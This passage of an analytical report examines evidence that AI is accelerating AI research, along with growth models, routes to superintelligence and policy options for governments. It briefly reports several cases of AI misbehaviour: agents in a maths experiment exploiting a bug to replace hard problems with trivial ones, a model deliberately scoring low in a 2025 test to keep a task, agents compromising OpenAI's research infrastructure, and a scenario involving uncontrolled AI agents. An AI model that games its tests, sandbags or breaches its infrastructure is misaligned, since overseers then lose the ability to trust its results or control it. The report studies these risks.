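AI might still be good at choosing which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But predicting the outcome of a defined experiment is a narrower task than deciding which experiment is worth a team's time.

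### How much faster AI is improving

The usual way to measure a speed-up is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare their work, but this has become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial with software developers no longer gave reliable results, mainly because many refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably benefited most from AI, so the trial was likely to underestimate its effect.

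Surveys probably err in the other direction. In a spring survey by METR (2026), AI users reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overrated AI's help.

The amount of code written is also a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code on average, but researchers do other things too, and people write more code when it becomes easier. METR (2026) built a model that allows for this. In its simplest version, the speed-up is 8 raised to the power of the share of work that is coding. A researcher becomes twice as productive if coding is a third of the work, and 2.8 times as productive if it is half.

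The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

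Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

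METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check the central finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the assessment. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's conclusion surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches this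 question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts a month earlier, so that change cannot explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

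Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at roughly twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In the papers for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed it.

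Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments still need chips and time. Estimates of how much less vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an Anthropic estimate implying that staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. METR's later finding fits the lower figure better, since nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff had become 40 times as productive by October. But AI may also have helped in ways that staff productivity does not capture, such as producing training data.

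Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's assessment gives fairly good evidence that the pace has increased, but much less evidence that each increase will cause another. Determining whether it will requires knowing how much extra research a better model can do and how much further progress that research produces.

### The growth model

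Economists use a simple equation for this kind of problem:

**dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ**

- **A** is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. **dA/dt** is how fast it is rising.
- **R** is research effort, such as the number of equally good researchers at work.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
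- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same researchers can keep raising efficiency by the same percentage each year. At β = 1, their percentage gain halves each time efficiency doubles.
- **c** is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

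The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to software research. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

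| λ (and therefore r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1, but slowing progress can still be fast. At r = 0.8, software would become a thousand times as efficient in about ten years. At r = 1.2, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 46 months, which is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. Real software would eventually approach physical limits, and r would fall below 1.

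Full automation could also suddenly increase R at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more compute to run than today's models. It also leaves no chips for experiments, so the useful number would be lower.

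### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly the number of people working on it grew.

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1, so the data favour acceleration but don't establish it.

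Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would duplicate work. One likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make r look too high. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of how AI automation affects the economy, cites a much lower λ of about 0.4 for work on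 the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. At that value, r would exceed 1 only if β were below 0.4.

Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, even though one brilliant researcher might have an idea that a million mediocre ones never would. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the number of people who published papers, which could bias r in either direction.

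Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done the most to develop the argument. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

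The two Forethought papers agree partly because both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence then available on software returns as suggestive but inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching human level.

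An experiment would help more than another analysis of the same history. A laboratory could hold its computing power fixed, vary the number of AI researchers and measure their progress. Until someone does this, the claim that r exceeds 1 will remain the least certain part of the argument.

### What could slow the loop

**Experiments need compute.** A million AI researchers with a fixed set of chips would have to share them to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found a software explosion would be impossible if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute experiments need in the past. But better algorithms have done the same for the largest training runs, so developers can make those runs bigger, and the experiments may have to grow with them.

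The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. They can already make some predictions from very small models, but a few important inventions show their full value only at large scale. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so the record doesn't settle the dispute.

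**Some tasks may resist automation.** If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, so choosing what to work on could be one of the tasks that remain. In a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

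Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the details of bottlenecks, so other experts cannot say whether they would agree.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a serious objection, but β already accounts for it, so subtracting it from an estimate of r would count it twice. Researchers at Google DeepMind reply that a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But with a fixed set of chips, it could do this only once, and further growth in the workforce would have to come from better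 software.

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but software can improve without new ones, which is why a software explosion could be so fast. However, the estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If much of the progress in that period depended on new chips, the software loop would weaken once the supply of chips stopped growing. A slower explosion that included chips and robots would still be possible.

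**Training takes time.** A frontier training run can last three months or more. In the example with r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes only 1.7 months, so to keep up, developers would have to improve existing models, as they already do to some extent, instead of training each new one from scratch. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time either method can save.

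The supply of human writing will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This should help with AI research, much of which is coding. It would help less in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work.

### Four routes to superintelligence

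An intelligence explosion is only one way AI might get from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first published in June, describes four routes.

1. **Scaling.** Developers keep adding chips and data to roughly the methods they use now. It is unclear how much ability each increase would bring.
2. **New methods.** Researchers replace today's approach with something much better, such as a system that keeps learning after its release. Nobody can forecast such discoveries reliably.
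3. **Groups of agents.** Many AGI agents divide up work as a company does, and together achieve what no single agent could. Researchers understand poorly how the abilities of such a group would grow.
4. **Recursive improvement.** AI improves the next generation of AI. Progress might explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

The routes can operate at the same time and reinforce one another. For scaling, the report estimates that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better software, roughly tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase. Superintelligence might therefore arrive without an intelligence explosion, though probably with more warning than an explosion would give.

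Recursive improvement can take several forms. An AI might write better code or design better chips for its successors, or produce proofs, tools and training data that they can use. Groups of agents might also specialise, work more efficiently and use the savings to run more agents. A company could therefore have a feedback loop even if no AI ever rewrote its own code.

Genewein and colleagues also list a bottleneck that the growth equation leaves out. Improving an AI requires being able to tell whether a change has made it better, and this becomes harder once the AI surpasses the people who write the tests. In one experiment they describe, agents were supposed to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating to the others and to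 the organisers, but could not stop it. An AI laboratory that automated its research without reliable tests could have the same problem on a larger scale, with scores rising quickly while its models hardly improved.

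## The case for and against preparing now

Nobody has measured whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating, and officials may have to decide how to prepare before anyone does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case for starting now in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

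They give roughly even odds to an explosion in software, but their case does not require one. They estimate that the research effort of the world's AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing about 4 percent a year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort. Total effort would only need to double each year to produce a century of progress in a decade, or grow somewhat faster if slow experiments and scarce equipment hold research back.

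Anthropic published its own warning in June 2026, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the research, but people still choose the direction of that research. Anthropic thinks current trends lead here. In the third, AI designs its own successors, which Anthropic says could happen "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

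The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

The case for preparing now combines five arguments that do not depend on one another, and some are much stronger than others.

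### Institutions are slow

Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. Winter and Bullock (2026) conclude in *Radical Optionality* that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably act too late. The table uses the growth model to estimate roughly how much more efficient AI software would be by the time a law took effect, if the first doubling took six months.

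| Pace of progress | Law takes 24 months | Law takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up (λ = 1.2) | 38 times (5.3 doublings) | About 1,800 times (10.8 doublings) |
| Stays constant (λ = 1) | 16 times (4 doublings) | 64 times (6 doublings) |
| Slows down (λ = 0.8) | 10 times (3.4 doublings) | 24 times (4.6 doublings) |

A two-year delay matters in all three cases, so this argument holds even without an intelligence explosion. The cases differ in the third year, which multiplies efficiency by about 47 if progress is speeding up but by only 2.4 if it is slowing down. The figure of 1,800 is only an illustration, because the model becomes unreliable as it approaches infinite growth.

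Slow institutions also limit what AI can do. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot bring an election forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for dangers that can arise without anyone's approval, such as cyberattacks, and weaker for changes that must go through hospitals, courts or parliaments.

### Some choices cannot be undone

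A regime could train AI to hold its values and then copy that AI unchanged for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that early rules for autonomous weapons and space resources may long outlast the reasons for them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most practical point is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources it brings to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have little reason to share. But a promise made in advance would do little unless the winner had to keep it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

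Premature rules can be hard to undo too. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. The fear of irreversible mistakes is thus a good reason to keep options open but a poor one to write detailed rules for technologies that nobody has seen. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves would leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

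### A leader could gain lasting power

If progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months ahead of its rival will have a growing lead in ability. With λ = 1.2, a developer six months ahead has software twice as efficient as its rival's after the first doubling, and eight times as efficient after the tenth.

Political power could also become more concentrated. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, because people would start with money, positions of authority and allies. If so, waiting for a superintelligence to restore the balance would be useless, since those who had seized power would control the superintelligence.

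So far, rivals have usually caught up within months, though catching up would be harder if the leader did not release its best models. More efficient software also does not directly provide military or industrial power. Anthropic does not expect self-improving AI by itself to change factories or societies immediately, so other states might have time to respond.

This argument supports limits on what any company or official can do alone. It is also the argument most likely to start a race, because each side may conclude that leading is the safest course.

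### Control may fail too fast to correct

Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic fears that such failures could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, although it also thinks better models might solve the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies extend trust gradually and would never put a robot in charge of anything important if it had stolen paper clips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that outside controls would be enough if the AI's aims were wrong.

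Gradually extending trust to a model works only if it behaves in tests as it will later. Two computer scientists at the University of Galway, writing in Stuff, describe a 2025 test in which OpenAI told a model that it would lose a task if it scored above 50 percent. The model answered only four of ten questions correctly, though it reliably did better elsewhere. A model used for research inside a laboratory can also influence its successor before any customer has tried either one.

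When agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in the summer of 2026, managers had time to pause some training for two weeks. If software efficiency were doubling every 1.7 months, a two-week pause would take up more than a quarter of the time needed for one doubling. The incident is good evidence that control can fail inside a leading company, but it is also evidence that people can still step in at the present pace of development.

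### Outsiders may not know that it has begun

Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI speeds up its own work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the promise is voluntary, and the company has already redacted much of METR's evidence. Even serious accidents may go unreported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates this risk with a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems (a public software repository) and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

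Insiders could also miss the start of an intelligence explosion, because if progress comes as a long series of modest advances, they may never agree that something serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision rose so quickly in 2026 that AI could reach such a trigger point before governments agree on how to measure it.

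Such secrecy is a good reason to require reports and inspections, but it is not a sign that an explosion is under way.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They think most benefits and risks come from use, which spreads slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but at most 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

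There are good reasons to adopt AI slowly in high-risk work. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan expects adoption to be slow even with recursive self-improvement.

The wider economy still fits this view fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) cited average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

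Software does not fit well with their view that adopting AI takes decades. In 2025 they described AI's effect on real-world software engineering as apparently modest. About a year later, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic sells the tool, so it is not a typical company, but the shift was not confined to Anthropic. GitHub received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic. Many of those changes may be worth little, but programmers clearly did not need decades to adopt AI. An intelligence explosion would depend mainly on how fast AI laboratories adopt AI, and hardly at all on adoption in places such as hospitals.

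Narayanan and Kapoor also expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Nothing in 2026 contradicts that. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. *AI is not normal technology* counters that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not much like earlier technologies.

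The argument has two limits that matter a great deal to governments. The 2025 essay excluded military AI, so it offers little reassurance about a rival's armed forces. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an attacker need not wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse relies instead on defenders' ability to use the same tools.

They also predicted, as a test of their view, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Success at raising donations would count only partly against the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly.

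### Present harms and company interests

Some critics think talk of an intelligence explosion distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Belsunces Gonçalves connects the promise of AGI with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, and argues that it makes private companies look like the rightful guardians of technology. If AI is a normal technology, surveillance, inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press deserve more attention than an AI takeover.

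The objection has some force because officials' time is limited. But there is little evidence that fear of an intelligence explosion is preventing action on present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor blame American inaction on decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency and auditing, two measures both camps support. Their scepticism is also no argument against laws on deepfakes or job losses, as a legal review in Jotwell notes.

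The companies' motives are a more serious problem. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, issued its warning as it was preparing to sell shares. A company whose product might soon build its own successor is likely to appeal to investors. OpenAI also announced that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

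Anthropic wants the world to have the option of an industry-wide pause, and expects it would join one if other leading developers verifiably stopped too. Nobody can yet verify that developers have stopped, so the offer commits Anthropic to little for now. Fortune described the company as urging a pause, which overstates its position.

Anthropic did publish evidence that makes its models look less impressive. When it picked moments when a researcher had chosen badly, its best model suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. METR's independent assessment also found a speed-up, so Anthropic's self-interest is no longer a good reason to doubt it.

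Companies' stake in AI remains a good reason to be wary of their forecasts and preferred remedies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, in a passage quoted in akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* In *Import AI 455* (2026), he calls this a reluctant view. He may well be sincere, but the estimate is still the judgement of one person with a stake in the matter.

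### The cost of a false alarm

A government that wrongly expected an intelligence explosion might restrict AI to a few trusted developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society more fragile. Computer worms did enormous damage in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise expose everyone who relied on it. Fewer outside researchers could look for such flaws, and a handful of companies or officials would hold more power.

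Such restrictions also tend to grow. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would soon have to license releases, and perhaps control what researchers publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

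The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) attributes pressure for state control to two groups. People who fear AI want global limits on it, and people who fear China want the government to exclude foreigners and review American models. A false alarm could also start a race, as Japan's computer project did on a small scale in the 1980s.

Events in 2026 have not weakened this objection. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

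But a lack of preparation can lead to the same result. Winter and Bullock expect a government that has learned nothing in advance to regulate harshly and badly once it becomes alarmed. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that governments that neglect their defences now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. The danger of a false alarm is therefore a strong objection to secrecy, bans and crash programmes, but a weak one to training officials or protecting hospitals.

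### A rule for deciding

The rule for responding to a warning about a rival can be adapted to this choice by separating the harm from the share of it that preparing would avoid:

**prepare if probability × harm × share of harm avoided > cost**

Only the share of harm avoided by acting now instead of later counts towards the case for preparing now. If a government could do the job equally well in two years, that share is close to zero, however severe the danger. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

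| | Explosion unlikely, early action useful | Explosion likely, early action nearly useless |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an explosion | 10% | 60% |
| Harm if nobody has prepared | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harm avoided by acting now | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected benefit | 10 | 3 |
| Cost | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Prepare | Do not prepare |

The official in the right-hand column thinks an explosion is six times as likely but has less reason to act. Two people can therefore argue about the probability when they actually disagree about whether a new agency or treaty would do any good. Preparing is worthwhile if it avoids more than 5 percent of the harm when the probability is 10 percent, or more than about 0.8 percent when the probability is 60 percent.

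The share can also be negative, as it would be if a crash programme provoked a race and increased the harm. A higher probability of an explosion would then make the programme a worse idea.

Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting money on preparation because so much is at stake. Suppose the harm would be $100 trillion, its probability is 10 percent, and a measure has a 5 percent chance of reducing the harm by 1 percent. The measure is then worth up to $5 billion. This estimate holds only if a failed measure does nothing worse than waste money. If the measure were equally likely to increase the harm by 1 percent, the expected benefit would be zero, which is why they favour building knowledge and legal capacity over early restrictions.

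Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there are no past intelligence explosions to estimate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They are right that the rule cannot produce a trustworthy number, but it can still show which input people disagree about and which measures pass it under almost any plausible estimates.

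### Steps that make sense under either view

The two camps agree on several policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. A machine-written abstract of the article lists the points of agreement as independent audits, openness from developers, a government able to track AI's progress, and no unmonitored recursive self-improvement. CFG's *AI preparedness*, written for European governments, identifies twenty policies that perform well in all five of the futures it considers.

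The table sorts some common proposals by whether they would be worth their cost without an explosion.

| Step | If AI spreads slowly | If an explosion comes | Must an explosion be likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government, with access to the best models | Better everyday regulation | Officials understand events sooner | No |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Exposes ordinary accidents and abuses | May reveal that it has begun | No |
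| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids, and screening of synthetic DNA orders | Fewer ordinary attacks succeed | Limits the damage from much stronger attackers | No |
| An agreed measure of how much AI research AI does | A useful record of progress | Less argument about when to act | No |
| Limits on open-weight models | Less competition and weaker defenders | May delay the spread of dangerous abilities | Yes |
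| A long pause in frontier development | Delays benefits | Gives time to improve control | Yes |
| A single national AGI project | Concentrates power for little gain | Fewer competing teams at home | Yes |

Even a likely explosion would not justify every step in the lower half. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the explosion earlier could make it gentler, because researchers would use up some of the easy software gains earlier. But an earlier start would also leave less time to hire staff, pass laws and improve control, so it could easily do more harm than good.

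Researching how to verify a pause costs less than pausing. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely could still fund this research, because without it a pause might be impossible to verify when the evidence justified one.

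## What governments have done about the warning, and the main proposals

American officials have written about the idea of an intelligence explosion since at least 2007, but for years they treated it as something to deal with later. Company leaders have since warned legislators in person about powerful AI, and heads of government argued about its dangers at the United Nations in September 2026, but few binding rules have followed.

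### From 2007 to the Senate hearings

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study for the US Congress, gives the Singularity less than one of its 20 pages. Jim Saxton, the committee's senior minority-party member, issued the study, so it was not a finding by Congress as a whole. It presents the Singularity as a possible stage after 2020, without taking a side on whether it will happen, and identifies the central assumption that AI will at some point start to speed up scientific discovery. The study also predicts that daily life will change much more slowly than science, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued at length 18 years later.

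The committee wrongly described the Singularity as the point where an exponential curve's growth rate becomes almost infinite. An exponential curve has no such point, and the growth model for AI research has one only if r is above 1.

The White House considered the question more directly in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that a government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on later ones.

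That is still a good argument for cheap measures, but not for a long pause in AI development. The officials also relied on a forecast that AGI was at least decades away and that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. That forecast now looks poor, since ten years later models arguably meet the looser definitions of AGI.

Senators heard much shorter forecasts in 2023 and 2024. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the same subcommittee that AGI might be only three years away.

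### What leaders said in 2026

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He compared people who fear AI with people who had warned about climate change. Trump also hoped the rest of the world would start saying "super intelligence", but the leaders who spoke after him kept using the old term (RTL Today, *'Globalist scheme'*, 2026).

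Reuters reported that by early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His position has therefore moved from dismissing the danger to accepting mild limits, such as the voluntary audits in the White House Accord. There is no sign that he has become more willing to accept international control.

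Other leaders at the General Assembly wanted more. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, citing a new UN scientific report that warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred cooperation to competing or slowing down. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and promised to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These are statements of intent, and the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution.

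Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that thinks it can control AI might readily accept international rules, or might see no need for a halt to development. The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement placed no limit on developing AI.

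On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and cite company leaders' own warnings as evidence. A court order could stop these companies without a treaty or a new law, but it would not bind their Chinese rivals.

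### How officials reacted in RAND's exercises

RAND has been running a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" to test how officials might handle an AI crisis. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss their options and advise the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts look for common themes across several runs.

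*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that begins when American intelligence agencies say that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. The participants found that they needed to judge whether both technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly.

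The participants' advice depended heavily on their own beliefs about AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if officials had to bypass normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In a real crisis, better intelligence about China might not settle this disagreement.

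In another scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants learn only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan, but if an AI were responsible, they would need China's help within days to contain it.

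Participants also identified steps that would be useful whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they did not know which systems they could shut down or which to disconnect first. Many thought the government had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out.

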